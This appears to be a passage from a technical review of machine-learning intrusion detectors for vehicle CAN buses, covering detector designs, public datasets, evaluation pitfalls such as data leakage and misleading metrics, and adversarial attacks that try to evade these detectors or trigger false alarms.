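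The usual tool for prediction is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory from each step to the next. Pawelec, Bridges and Combs (2018), in *Towards a CAN IDS based on a neural-network data field predictor*, trained one LSTM per CAN ID on raw bits, so they did not need the manufacturer's signal database. The network takes the last ten payloads with that ID, each as 64 bits, and predicts the eleventh. The error e is the distance between the predicted and actual payloads, the square root of the summed squared differences over the 64 bits. To judge whether an error is large, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the errors on the training data, and then

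z = (e − μ) / σ

p = 1 − Φ(z)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Suppose the errors in training average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. A new payload with an error of 2.0 gives z = 4 and p of about 0.00003, so an error this large would be very rare if errors followed a bell curve.

The researchers trained the model on part of a 141-second drive and then injected one fixed payload for 15 seconds. For the wheel-speed message, p dropped sharply during the attack. For the message that seems to switch the reversing lights, p was close to zero even when there was no attack. They concluded that choosing a threshold in advance "seems problematic".

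Two details of the method probably contributed. First, μ and σ were calculated from the network's training data, where errors are smaller than on new traffic, so ordinary errors looked extreme. A separate calibration set would avoid this. Second, the output layer is a softmax, which forces the 64 outputs to add up to 1. The network therefore cannot predict a payload with ten 1s well, and the error depends partly on how many 1s the payload contains.

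*ATHENA* instead uses an LSTM to predict when each message should arrive. It subtracts two standard deviations from the prediction and stores the result as a timing rule. The LSTM runs before detection starts, so during detection the car only has to compare each frame's timing with a stored number.

### Autoencoders and a threshold from normal scores

An autoencoder is a network with a narrow middle. It squeezes its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. After training on normal traffic it rebuilds normal traffic well, because it has learned regularities such as engine speed rising with road speed in a given gear. It usually rebuilds traffic that breaks these regularities badly. For an input of n values x₁ to xₙ and their reconstructions x̂₁ to x̂ₙ, the usual score is the mean squared reconstruction error:

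E = (1/n) × [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

Engineers set the threshold by computing E for every window in the calibration set and taking a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile. With the 99th percentile, the expected false positive rate is 1%, provided that future driving resembles the calibration drive.

This invented example uses four signals, each scaled from 0 to 1: road speed (1 means 200 km/h), engine speed, accelerator position and brake pressure. Of the 1,000 windows in the calibration set, 10 score above 0.004, so the threshold is 0.004.

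| Situation | Actual values | Rebuilt values | Score E | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising at 100 km/h | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.00 | 0.49, 0.42, 0.30, 0.01 | 0.0002 | No |
| Same, with speed forged as 20 km/h | 0.10, 0.40, 0.30, 0.00 | 0.38, 0.36, 0.29, 0.02 | 0.0201 | Yes |
| Same, with speed forged as 90 km/h | 0.45, 0.40, 0.30, 0.00 | 0.48, 0.41, 0.30, 0.01 | 0.0003 | No |
| Genuine emergency stop from 80 km/h | 0.40, 0.25, 0.00, 0.95 | 0.40, 0.28, 0.05, 0.80 | 0.0065 | Yes |

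In the forged 20 km/h case, the other three signals still match a car at motorway speed, so the network reconstructs a speed of 76 km/h. The squared error for speed alone is 0.28² = 0.0784. Adding the small errors of the other signals gives 0.0805, and dividing by four gives 0.0201, five times the threshold. The smaller forgery of 90 km/h goes undetected. The emergency stop triggers a false alarm because the calibration drive included few or no such stops. Raising the threshold to 0.01 would remove this false alarm and still catch the large forgery, but would miss more medium-sized ones.

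Designs differ mainly in what they feed the autoencoder. *A Robust Multi-Stage Intrusion Detection System for In-Vehicle Network Security* (2024) gives it both the CAN ID and the payload, because bytes that are normal under one ID may be abnormal under another. CANet runs a separate LSTM for each ID and combines their outputs into a single representation of the vehicle's state, from which it reconstructs all the signals. CANShield arranges the signals as an image with time along one axis and feeds it to a convolutional autoencoder.

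*CAN We Trust Your Results?* compared CANet and CANShield using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks and the share of normal traffic that a detector classifies correctly (50% is chance). Both scored 91% on SynCAN, a synthetic dataset. On ROAD, which was recorded from a real car, CANet scored 70% and CANShield 76%. On a third dataset, also from a real car, CANet scored 66% and CANShield 59%. SynCAN has few signals and they behave alike, whereas a real car's signals include smoothly changing speeds, switches and counters. Retuning the two networks made little difference.

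These figures are also somewhat optimistic because, for detectors that output a score, the comparison used the threshold with the best F1, which can only be found using labelled attacks. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but an engineer who trains only on normal traffic has to set the threshold without labelled attacks.

### Isolation forests

An isolation forest predicts and rebuilds nothing. It measures how easily random cuts separate a frame from the others. The algorithm takes a sample of normal frames, picks a byte at random, picks a random cut-off within that byte's range and splits the sample in two. It repeats this on each half until every frame stands alone or the tree reaches a depth limit, and it builds many such trees. To score a new frame, it passes the frame down every tree and counts the splits. An odd frame tends to end up alone after a few cuts, while a typical one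 sits in a crowd and takes many. The score is

s = 2^(−h / c)

where h is the average number of splits for this frame and c is the average expected for a tree of that size, about 10.2 for trees built from 256 frames. A frame that takes 4 splits on average scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44. The threshold can again come from a quantile of normal scores.

An isolation forest is fast and needs little memory. The prevention prototype that Khandelwal and Shreejith warn about runs one on payloads and destroys suspect frames. A forest that processes one payload at a time should do well against random bytes, but it cannot detect a replayed frame. It may also miss a payload whose bytes are each ordinary but wrong in combination, because each cut uses a single byte.

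### Why anomaly models flag rare driving

Anomaly scores measure how unusual an input is compared with the training data, whatever the cause. *Deep Multi-Task Learning for Anomalous Driving Detection* (2019) describes an LSTM autoencoder that flags unusual driving in CAN sensor data, using much the same method that others use to find intruders. It fits a multivariate normal distribution to the reconstruction errors on the training data, then scores each new error by its Mahalanobis distance from the centre. An error in a signal that is always hard to reconstruct therefore counts for less than an error of the same size in one that is normally easy.

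In practice, a threshold on reconstruction error rarely separates harmless samples cleanly from malicious ones. *FALCON-C* (2026), which applies an autoencoder to network connections between vehicles rather than to CAN frames, found that most harmless samples had errors below 0.5. But a small group of harmless samples in the training data had errors of about 1.6, and another harmless sample had an error of about 0.7, very close to that of a malicious one. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the whole group at 1.6, and raising it above 1.6 to avoid this would miss every attack with an error below the new threshold.

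Training on more varied recordings reduces false alarms, since an autoencoder trained on a thousand emergency stops will reconstruct the next one well. It also widens what the model treats as normal, which makes forged messages easier to hide. The training data would need enough examples of each unusual condition, such as cold starts, towing, a failing sensor and a wheel spinning on ice, and real faults may look very much like attacks.

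### One detector of each kind on a single chip

Khandelwal and Shreejith combine the two kinds of training. Their device runs a supervised LSTM and an autoencoder at the same time and raises an alert if either one does.

The supervised part classifies one frame at a time. It packs the ID and payload into 20 four-bit numbers and feeds them to the LSTM in two halves. The LSTM's memory resets after every frame, so the model does not track traffic over time. It has only about 6,200 parameters. On 620,200 test frames from the Car-Hacking dataset it made 11 errors, flagging 7 genuine frames as fuzzing and missing 4 fuzzing frames. Its results varied more on a second dataset with three cars, and it detected only 92% of fuzzing frames for a Chevrolet Spark. The researchers attribute this to the small number of fuzzing examples for that car.

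The autoencoder reads blocks of 100 consecutive IDs, written as a grid of 100 × 12 bits, and ignores payloads. Its score is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ between the grid and its reconstruction. Khandelwal and Shreejith trained it only on normal traffic and chose the lowest threshold that gave no false alarms on a separate calibration set.

| Attack | Frame classifier (LSTM) | ID-sequence autoencoder |
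|---|---|---|
| Flooding, fuzzing and injection like those in the recordings | Detects nearly all, with weaker results on one car | Detects 94% to 100% of blocks |
| A new attack that changes the order or frequency of IDs | May miss it | Can detect it |
| Replay of unaltered frames | Likely to miss it | Can detect it if the extra frames disturb the order |
| Forged payload in the normal ID order, similar to a trained attack | Can detect it | Likely to miss it |
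| Forged payload in the normal ID order, unlike any trained attack | May miss it | Likely to miss it |

The last row describes a well-made masquerade, so the combination still does not cover the most serious threat. Khandelwal and Shreejith acknowledge this limitation and suggest giving the autoencoder payload or timing data. They also say that the "unseen" attacks in their tests are familiar types that they kept out of the autoencoder's training.

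The calibration set had only 150 blocks per car, which is 15,000 frames, or seven and a half seconds of traffic at 2,000 frames a second. Zero false alarms in 150 blocks is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%. In the attack recordings, the autoencoder flagged none of the 1,785 harmless blocks from the Hyundai Sonata, but 27 of the 1,504 (1.8%) from the Spark. Because either detector can raise an alert, the combined system has at least as many false alarms as the worse of the two.

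Both models run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The LSTM takes 0.25 milliseconds per frame and the autoencoder 0.42 milliseconds per block. The models occupy separate areas of the chip, so they can run at the same time, and two buffers let one block fill while the autoencoder processes the previous one. The autoencoder's real delay is much longer because a block of 100 frames takes 50 milliseconds to fill at 2,000 frames a second. Smaller blocks of 10 or 50 frames shortened the wait but made detection worse.

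### What quantisation buys

Neural networks normally store each number in 32 bits. Quantisation rounds the numbers to fewer bits, which saves memory and allows simpler arithmetic circuits. Khandelwal and Shreejith's autoencoder has 47,425 parameters, so storing each in 8 bits instead of 32 shrinks them from about 190 kilobytes to about 47.

The researchers used 8-bit weights for the LSTM and tried several precisions for its activations, the values that pass between layers. On their hardware, the resources needed for activations grow exponentially with the number of bits. Six-bit activations gave the lowest validation loss. They trained the LSTM with rounding in place so that the model could adapt to it, but rounded the autoencoder after training.

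The rounding reduced the autoencoder's recall on the Sonata from 96.8% to 94.2% for the hardest attack, which sends forged messages under selected IDs. It also shifted the reconstruction errors, so the threshold had to move from 68 to 73 for the Sonata and from 49 to 52 for the Spark. A detector calibrated on a workstation therefore has to be calibrated again after it is compressed for the car.

Coarser rounding saves time and energy but causes more errors. An earlier network by the same researchers used 2-bit numbers and needed 0.11 milliseconds and 0.23 millijoules per frame, compared with 0.25 milliseconds and 0.8 millijoules for the new LSTM. The earlier network made 147 errors in 180,000 frames, about 46 times the new model's error rate on the same dataset. The two networks also differ in design, so the rounding accounts for only part of the difference. For a system that acts on its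 alerts, the lower error rate seems worth the extra fraction of a millijoule per frame.

The FPGA's advantage is mainly lower power use. The autoencoder ran about as fast on it as a similar 8-bit model did on a small graphics processor (0.42 against 0.41 milliseconds). Cheaper hardware may be enough for some designs. *Characterization of Neural Networks Automatically Mapped on Automotive-grade Microcontrollers* (2021) reports running an LSTM autoencoder for CAN traffic on the kind of processor that ordinary ECUs use.

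### A cloud model that teaches the car

Compression makes a detector small enough to run in a car, but it does not help the detector recognise attacks missing from the car's training data. Liu and colleagues' CANMentor addresses this by using a large language model in the cloud to train small detectors in vehicles.

The detector in the car is a bidirectional LSTM of less than 1 megabyte that processes windows of 64 frames. For each frame, it receives the 11-bit ID, the 64-bit payload and the time since the previous frame. The detector always classifies a window in the car first. If its highest class probability is below 0.90, the car sends the window to the cloud for a second classification. The car also sends a random 0.5% of the remaining windows, because a detector can assign a high probability to the wrong class when an attack was rare in its training data.

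Raw CAN data can reveal a lot about a driver, so the car sends an altered copy. A second network flips 40% of the bits in the ROAD data and 35% in the Car-Hacking data, choosing them so that the copy still looks like the same class of traffic. The researchers' best attempt to recover the original bits made at most 5.5% fewer errors than guessing without the copy.

The cloud model is a ready-made language model of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers kept its weights frozen and trained small added matrices on labelled CAN recordings. An encoder turns each frame directly into the kind of vector that the language model normally gets for a word, so the model receives no text. Training it on altered copies as well raised its average F1 across classes on those copies from between 0.23 and 0.35 to at least 0.97.

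The car uses the cloud's answer for the current decision only if it arrives within a latency limit, and otherwise keeps its own. Liu and colleagues make this limit configurable but give no value for it. They measured 0.6 milliseconds for the local decision, about 3 to 4 for the altered copy and 27 to 34 for the language model, using a laptop graphics processor for the vehicle's part. The cloud's answer therefore takes more than 30 milliseconds before any network delay. A busy bus carries over 60 frames in that time, so the answer can correct an alert but arrives too late to stop the frame that caused it.

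The car stores every reply from the cloud model, including late ones, and periodically retrains its detector to match them, a technique called knowledge distillation. The detector learns the cloud model's full set of probabilities, for example 70% fuzzing, 20% forged speed and 10% normal, which carries more information than a single label. Retraining gives more weight to confident replies and penalises departures from previous behaviour, so that the detector does not lose abilities it already had.

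| Simulated vehicle and its weakness | Before | After, with three different cloud models |
|---|---|---|
| ROAD vehicle 3: coolant attacks detected | 0.6% | 73% to 90% |
| ROAD vehicle 4: normal windows recognised as normal | 27% | 93% to 94% |
| Car-Hacking vehicle 0: flooding detected | 13% | 98% to 99% |

These gains are large, and larger than those from a conventional teacher of similar size to the smallest language model, about 3 gigabytes. But vehicle 4 still flags about 6% of normal windows as attacks after training, which is far too many for a system that acts automatically. In each dataset, the "vehicles" are slices of recordings from a single car, so the experiment shows that one slice can make up for gaps in another but does not test transfer between car models.

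Models still transfer poorly to unfamiliar recordings. The smallest language model, trained only on Car-Hacking data, classified 64% of the ROAD windows correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In the same test, the conventional networks put every window into one class.

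## Testing a detector on recorded traffic

Attacking a moving car is dangerous, and it requires a car the experimenters can afford to damage, a safe place to drive it and the skill to work out what its messages mean. Most researchers therefore test their detectors on recordings that others have published. Verma, Iannacone and colleagues, who released the ROAD recordings, examined the older public datasets one by one in *Addressing the Lack of Comparability & Testing in CAN Intrusion Detection Research* (2020). They found that most of the attacks were too easy to detect to test a method properly. Readers therefore need to know what the recordings contain before they can interpret a detector's score.

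### The public recordings

| Dataset | Vehicle | Recorded traffic | Attacks | Confirmed effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Hacking (2018) | Hyundai Sonata | 8 min normal, 7 h 22 min with attacks | Flooding, fuzzing, forged gear and engine speed | Not confirmed |
| Survival Analysis (2018) | Hyundai Sonata, Kia Soul, Chevrolet Spark | 3.5 min normal, 9 min with attacks | Flooding, fuzzing, forged payloads under one ID | Yes, the cars malfunctioned |
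| SynCAN (2019) | None, the signals are synthetic | 24 h 45 min in all | Flooding, suspension, masquerade | Impossible to check |
| ROAD (2020) | One undisclosed car from the mid-2010s | 3 h normal, 27 min with attacks | Fuzzing, well-timed fabrication, simulated masquerade, a disabled accelerator | Yes, on a rolling road |
| can-train-and-test (2023) | Chevrolet Impala, Traverse and Silverado, Subaru Forester | 91.8 million attack-free frames | Nine types, including several forged signals at once | Yes for many forged signals, on public roads |
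| CAN-MIRGU (2024) | One undisclosed electric car from 2016 | 17 h normal, 2 h 55 min with attacks | 26 real injections, 10 simulated suspensions and masquerades | Yes for most injections, at up to 30 mph |

The Hacking and Countermeasure Research Lab (HCRL) produced the first two. Its Car-Hacking set is the most widely used of all. Verma and colleagues decoded the signals and found that the car was being driven in the normal recording but not during the attacks. Even the unforged traffic in the attack files therefore differs from the traffic used to train a detector on the normal recording, and no processing can repair this. Each attack file also ends with a long silence, about 3,000 seconds in three of the four. Cutting the files where the silence begins, as Verma and colleagues advise, leaves about 2 hours 25 minutes of the 7 hours 22 minutes.

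The Survival Analysis set repeats the same attacks on three cars, which is rare, but it has only 60 to 90 seconds of normal traffic per car. SynCAN, from Bosch, has the subtlest masquerade attacks, including signals that drift slowly from their true values. It contains decoded signals rather than frames, so a detector that needs raw payloads cannot use it. It also has no spare normal traffic for measuring false alarms.

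When researchers forged four very different wheel speeds for the ROAD dataset, the accelerator stopped working, and in some runs the car needed a restart. In four other recordings, the car holds a fixed speed whatever the driver does with the accelerator pedal. These contain no forged frames because the researchers recorded only the aftermath of an exploit they kept secret. To hide the car's identity, they also deleted diagnostic messages and replaced many others, including those without a regular cycle, with a filler frame. ROAD therefore can't be used to test how a detector reacts to a button press or a workshop tool, both plausible causes of false alarms.

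*can-train-and-test* recorded six drivers on the road and logged parked cars with the engine off. The 2016 Silverado forced the researchers' device off the bus within seconds if the device sent forged frames too fast, so they slowed the attacks until the car tolerated them. CAN-MIRGU comes from Rajapaksha (2024), *Protecting vehicles from cyberattacks*, a doctoral thesis written with the engineering firm Horiba MIRA. Most of its attacks set off warning lights and sounds. Two that forged the gear selector were more dangerous. One payload made the steering stiff, and another, almost identical, made it so loose that the car overreacted to small movements. The thesis describes every injection as physically verified, but it records no visible change for the flood and the replays.

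### What makes a recording easy

In the Car-Hacking dataset's flooding attack, a forged frame goes out every 0.3 milliseconds, or about 3,300 a second, on a bus that normally carries about 2,000. The forged gear and engine-speed messages add 1,000 a second. A program that only counted frames would detect these attacks, so a neural network's near-perfect score on them shows little about how good the network is. The problem is widespread. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* cites a review of 42 detectors in which 86% of the papers dealt with fabrication attacks like these and 7% with masquerade attacks.

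The way researchers divide the data can inflate scores further. A common method is to merge the recordings, cut them into windows and put a random 80% in the training set. If the window moves one frame at a time, two neighbouring windows of 29 frames share 28 frames. With this split, 96% of the test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The detector is then scored on attacks that also appear in training windows from half a millisecond earlier. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model during training.

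Guerra and colleagues also merged logs before an 80/20 split, and one of their perfect scores may rest on little evidence. Their single-attack LSTM had an F1 of 1.0000 on ROAD's forged coolant temperature attack. ROAD has only one original recording of that attack, with 43 forged frames, so the test set held about nine of them, all from the same recording as the training examples.

Leakage can be extreme when messages repeat. Le and Alsmadi (2025), in *Intrusion Detection in Internet of Vehicles Using Machine Learning*, found only 3,568 distinct frames among the 1,408,219 in CICIoV2024, another public dataset. The 109,819 frames with forged signals were copies of just 20 messages. Under a random split, a model that memorised those 20 would look like an excellent detector, and other researchers have reported perfect scores on this dataset. After Le and Alsmadi removed the duplicates, their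 best tree models still had 99.8% accuracy, but the average F1 across the six classes was 0.82. That average depends on at most about a dozen attack frames in the test set. Assigning each whole recording to either training or testing is a better remedy than removing duplicates, because it preserves the order of the traffic.

A simulated attack may leave traces that a real one would not. Verma and colleagues expected ROAD's masquerades, which they made by deleting genuine frames, to defeat detectors based on timing. Rajapaksha tested a small recurrent network that predicts each CAN ID from the IDs around it, without using payloads. It detected between 86% and 100% of the windows in four of ROAD's masquerades, but none in SynCAN's three masquerades, which leave the ID order unchanged. The network probably detected the ROAD attacks because each forged frame sits slightly later in the sequence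 than the frame it replaced. CAN-MIRGU's masquerades were also made by deleting genuine frames, so high scores for ID-based detectors on either dataset probably overstate how well they would do against a careful intruder.

Finally, most datasets cover one car and a few hours. Bus load differs greatly between car models, so a timing threshold set on one car may not work on another. A parked car with the engine off sends fewer IDs and far fewer frames, and *can-train-and-test* predicts that a detector trained only on driving would raise many false alarms in that state. Rarely sent messages need the most data. Rajapaksha's ID model, trained on four hours of normal driving, predicted 17 of the car's 56 IDs with less than 80% accuracy, and most of those IDs were infrequent.

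### Precision, recall and the Matthews coefficient

Four counts describe a detector's results on a test set. True positives (TP) are attack windows that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are attack windows that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless windows that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless windows that it passes. The usual scores follow from these:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

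precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1. A detector that does no better than chance scores 0, and a detector scores high only when it does well on both classes.

A hypothetical test has 100,000 windows of 25 milliseconds each, or about 42 minutes of driving. Attack traffic takes up 200 of those windows, or 5 seconds. The detector catches 90% of the attack windows and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

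| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack windows | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless windows | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |

Accuracy is 98.98%, but a detector that never raised an alert would have an accuracy of 99.8%. Precision is 180 / 1,178, or 15%, so about 17 of every 20 alerts are false. Recall is 90%, F1 is 0.26 and MCC is 0.37.

Precision also depends on the share of attack traffic in the test. In the Car-Hacking attack files, 13% to 16% of frames are forged. If 15% of the windows in the example were attacks, the same detector would have 94% precision. On the road almost all traffic is harmless, so published precision figures are nearly always too optimistic.

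Averaging can also hide a detector's failure. *can-train-and-test* ranks BIRCH, a clustering algorithm, first in two of its benchmark tests, with F1 scores of 0.962 and 0.998. These scores appear to be averages over the normal and attack classes, weighted by the number of frames in each. In the first test, BIRCH's accuracy was 0.9745 and its precision was 0.9497, which is 0.9745 squared. A detector that called every frame normal would get exactly these numbers if 97.45% of the frames were normal. The figures in the second test fit the same pattern, so BIRCH probably detected no attacks in either test.

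Published results can also contain arithmetic mistakes. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* describes an attempt to reproduce a widely cited detector, whose published table had apparently swapped true positives with true negatives, inflating the scores. The original researchers confirmed the error. Readers can often catch such mistakes by checking whether true positives plus false negatives equal the number of attack frames in the dataset.

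### Scores on harder data, new cars and new attacks

Studies that run the same detectors on several datasets find large differences in performance. Guerra and colleagues tested LCCDE, which combines three differently trained sets of decision trees. It had an F1 of at least 0.9995 on Car-Hacking and on a second HCRL dataset with three parked cars, but averaged 0.32 on ROAD. Part of this drop comes from ROAD's overlapping fabrication and masquerade labels, which limit the average F1 of any model that reads one frame at a time to about 0.55 across the eleven attack classes. Only the rest of the drop, from 0.55 to 0.32, reflects the model's performance. CANet and CANShield, whose results don't have this labelling problem, also did much worse on real cars than on SynCAN.

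The most direct test of unfamiliar conditions is in *can-train-and-test*, which trained each model once and tested it four times, once for each combination of cars and attack types that were or were not in the training data. The table gives the F1 for the attack class in one of the dataset's four parts, and the accuracy of one model for comparison.

| Model and measure | Known car, known attacks | New car, known attacks | Known car, new attacks | New car, new attacks |
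|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra Trees (similar to a random forest), F1 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| k-nearest neighbours, F1 | 0.33 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| Linear support vector machine, F1 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| Extra Trees, accuracy | 99.2% | 97.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Detection fell sharply when the car or the attack was new, but accuracy stayed above 97% and was highest in the test where the model detected no attacks. The F1 scores are best cases, because the paper reports each model at the settings that gave its highest F1. The models were weak even on familiar data, so the table doesn't show how far a good detector's performance would fall.

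The failure on a new car is not surprising, because manufacturers assign IDs and encode signals differently. If a classifier learns that a certain payload under a certain ID is forged, that rule is specific to one model of car. A manufacturer could train a separate detector for each model it sells, but new attacks are a harder problem because nobody can record them in advance.

### Rajapaksha's test in a moving car

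Few researchers have run a detector inside a car under attack. Rajapaksha did so with the electric car from CAN-MIRGU, which uses 56 IDs and sends about 2,000 frames a second. The detector ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, wired to the car's central gateway because the diagnostic socket gave access only to diagnostic messages. Professional drivers kept the car at or below 30 mph on a proving ground, with its autonomous mode off.

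The detector combined two models trained only on normal traffic. One was a version of the ID predictor described above. The other was a set of autoencoders, one per ID, which checked each payload against related bytes from other messages. In the first version, the two models together needed 0.56 milliseconds per frame, but a new frame arrived every 0.5 milliseconds, so after five minutes the detector would have been 36 seconds behind the traffic. Splitting the work into smaller models cut the time to 0.44 milliseconds, which was just fast enough and used 78% of the processor.

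The thesis reports a detection rate above 99% for 23 attacks, with a latency of 25 milliseconds. During the drives, Rajapaksha saw alerts appear promptly after each attack began. The detection rates came later, from running the same models on a laptop over the recorded attacks. These results cover 29 attacks rather than 23. For 27 of them, at least one of the two models detected more than 99% of the attack windows. The other two were a forged wiper message (92.6%) and a masquerade of the brake and fog lights (98.8%).

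| Attack | ID model: detected / false positives | Payload model: detected / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Forged brake warning | 100% / 1.3% | 92.7% / 0.8% |
| Forged parking brake | 100% / 0% | 91.4% / 0% |
| Forged wiper message | 86.2% / 5.2% | 92.6% / 3.8% |
| Steering-angle masquerade | 71.1% / 0.4% | 99.9% / 0.1% |
| Suspension of a rarely sent ID | 86.2% / 2.7% | 100% / 0.7% |

Each model catches attacks that the other misses, so there is a good case for running both, though this also produces the false alarms of both. The detector classifies traffic 40 times a second, so even a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean a false alert every 25 seconds on average. The table's false positive rates come from the harmless parts of the attack recordings, not from long ordinary drives.

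The 25 milliseconds is essentially the length of the window that the detector analyzes. About 50 frames cross the bus in that time, and Rajapaksha noted that the car reacted almost instantly to nearly every injection. An alert at that speed can limit an attack but will often come after the car has started to react.

The test was stricter than most because no drive appeared in both the training and test data. The normal training data came from public roads in May and June 2023, and the attacks came from October. But the test used only one car, at low speed on a closed track, and all the suspensions and masquerades were simulated afterwards. The result is good evidence that a cheap computer can keep up with traffic on a real bus and recognise many injections. It is much weaker evidence about false alarms, and it does not cover other cars.

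### A test protocol

Most of these problems are avoidable with data that already exist. A sound test would include the following steps.

1. Assign whole drives to training, calibration or testing before doing anything else. Cutting windows, scaling values and creating artificial attack examples should all come after the split. If possible, the test drives should be weeks or months later than the training drives.
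2. Hold out at least one vehicle. For a detector meant to work on any car, test it there unchanged. For one that a manufacturer would train separately for each model, retrain it on normal traffic from the new car, but give it no attacks from that car.
3. Hold out attack types. Train without one type, test on it, and repeat for each type in turn. Althunayyan (2025), in *Detection of Cyberattacks in In-Vehicle Networks Using a Hierarchical Federated Learning Framework*, reports results for unseen attacks separately from those for known ones, which is good practice. An attacker who knows the detector and adapts to it needs a test of its own.
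4. Run simple rivals on the same data: a list of permitted IDs, a timing rule for each ID and a detector that never alerts. If a timing rule does as well as the neural network, the recording is too easy to justify the network.
5. Use the final version of the detector, after any compression, on the hardware that will go into the car. Measure the delay from the first forged frame to the alert.
6. Publish all four counts for each attack, with precision, recall and MCC for the attack class alone. A single average across attacks can conceal one that the detector never catches.
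7. Report false positives per hour, measured on long attack-free drives that include emergency stops, cold starts, parked cars and workshop visits. State how many hours the test covered, because a detector with no false alarms in ROAD's three hours of normal traffic could still average one an hour.

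## Attackers who target the detector

The people who made the public recordings forged frames to affect a car, with no detector in mind. An intruder who expects a detector can choose frames to mislead it, either by making forged traffic look normal so that no alert appears, which is called evasion, or by making harmless traffic look malicious so that the detector raises a false alarm. Poisoning is a separate threat, which *AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity* (2026) defines as corrupting the data or updates that a model learns from. It mainly concerns detectors that keep learning in use, such as a voltage classifier that updates itself.

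If a system only logs alerts, induced false alarms may lead people to ignore the real ones. If alerts trigger actions, an intruder can use a false alarm to make the vehicle discard a genuine message or switch off a working function, without needing a frame that can brake or steer. Contradictory frames made the Jeep's brake ECU turn off collision prevention in this way. Zenden, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Resilience of Machine Learning-Based IDS for Automotive Networks*, consider a false positive rate close to zero essential in cars. They argue that manufacturers lack the means to handle such incidents remotely, and that automatic handling could cause needless outages on a large scale.

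An attacker can easily trigger an alert by flooding the bus or sending an unknown ID, and that alert will be correct. To make the car act against a message it needs, the attacker has to make the alert point to that message, and might try to do this by slightly changing ordinary payloads.

### Small payload changes on the ROAD recordings

*Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) tests attempts to trigger false alarms and attempts to hide attacks against the same five detectors. Four are tree models, namely a single decision tree, a random forest, Extra Trees and XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The fifth is a small neural network. Each classifies one frame at a time from its eight data bytes, without the ID or any timing. The researchers merged ROAD's fuzzing attack and five of its fabrication attacks into 1.55 million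 frames, 3.2% of them forged. They then shuffled the frames and trained on 70% of them.

The remaining 30% held 450,554 harmless frames and 14,899 forged ones. On this unaltered traffic, the tree models raised between 929 and 966 false alarms, or about 0.2% of the harmless frames, and missed about 11% of the forged ones. The neural network raised 384 false alarms but missed 25% of the forged frames. The random shuffle causes data leakage, which probably makes all five models look more accurate than they are.

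Hossain and Moriano then altered the frames with three standard methods, which calculate how a neural network's error changes with each input and shift the inputs accordingly. They kept the ID and length fixed and changed each data byte, which ranges from 0 to 255, by at most 1 in some runs and 5 in others. They calculated the changes on a neural network and reused the altered frames against the tree models.

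The attempts to raise false alarms had little success. In the worst case, the neural network flagged 1.8% of the altered harmless frames in the coolant-temperature recordings, but none of the originals. No tree model flagged more than 1.4%. Some altered sets produced fewer false alarms than the original traffic.

Missed attacks rose far more. The table shows the share of forged frames missed before and after the strongest of the three methods changed each byte by up to 5. The "before" percentages come from the paper's counts for each attack.

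| Attack | Decision tree | Extra Trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0% → 31% | 0% → 0% | 2% → 4% |
| Forged maximum speed | 3% → 45% | 3% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| Reversing light forged off | 43% → 95% | 43% → 99.7% | 63% → 86% |
| Reversing light forged on | 2% → 95% | 2% → 50% | 11% → 46% |

The "after" figures for some attacks cover fewer frames, apparently because the procedure discarded altered frames that broke CAN's rules, so the neural network's small improvement on forged speed probably means nothing. The counts also include training data, since the last attack in the table has more forged frames than the whole test set. Including it should have helped the detectors, but the tree models still missed most of the altered reversing-light frames. The two weaker methods hardly increased the tree models' misses.

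Hossain and Moriano rate Extra Trees as the most robust model overall. In the table this holds for fuzzing and forged maximum speed, but the neural network missed fewer altered frames than Extra Trees in both reversing-light attacks. They also report that the neural network missed 100% of the altered coolant frames, but there were only six of these, and the network had already missed all 88 unaltered ones. The procedure produced no valid altered frames for the forged wheel speeds, so there is no evasion result for that attack.

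The MCC scores cast some doubt on the finding about false alarms. The researchers counted false alarms on harmless frames alone and missed attacks on forged frames alone, but calculated the MCC on a mixture of the two. In the recordings with the reversing light forged on, the simplest method raised the decision tree's false alarms only from 1,737 to 2,025 and left its misses at 273, yet the tree's MCC fell from 0.93 to 0.12. For its MCC to fall that far, the tree would have to miss more than nine in ten forged frames or flag about two-thirds of the harmless ones. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

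### Why detectors in the Cardiff study were easy to provoke

Aloraini and Javed (2024), of Cardiff University, got the opposite result on false alarms in *Adversarial Attacks in Intrusion Detection Systems*. They trained the same five types of model on the Car-Hacking dataset. On unaltered test traffic with 4.27 million harmless frames, the tree models together raised one false alarm and the neural network raised 243. They then altered all 14.2 million harmless frames in the dataset, again by at most 1 or 5 per byte and without changing the ID. The table gives the highest share of altered harmless frames that each model flagged in either study.

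| Model | Hossain and Moriano, ROAD | Aloraini and Javed, Car-Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.4% | 89% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 66% |
| Extra Trees | 0.5% | 75% |
| XGBoost | 1.0% | 49% |
| Neural network | 1.8% | 39% |

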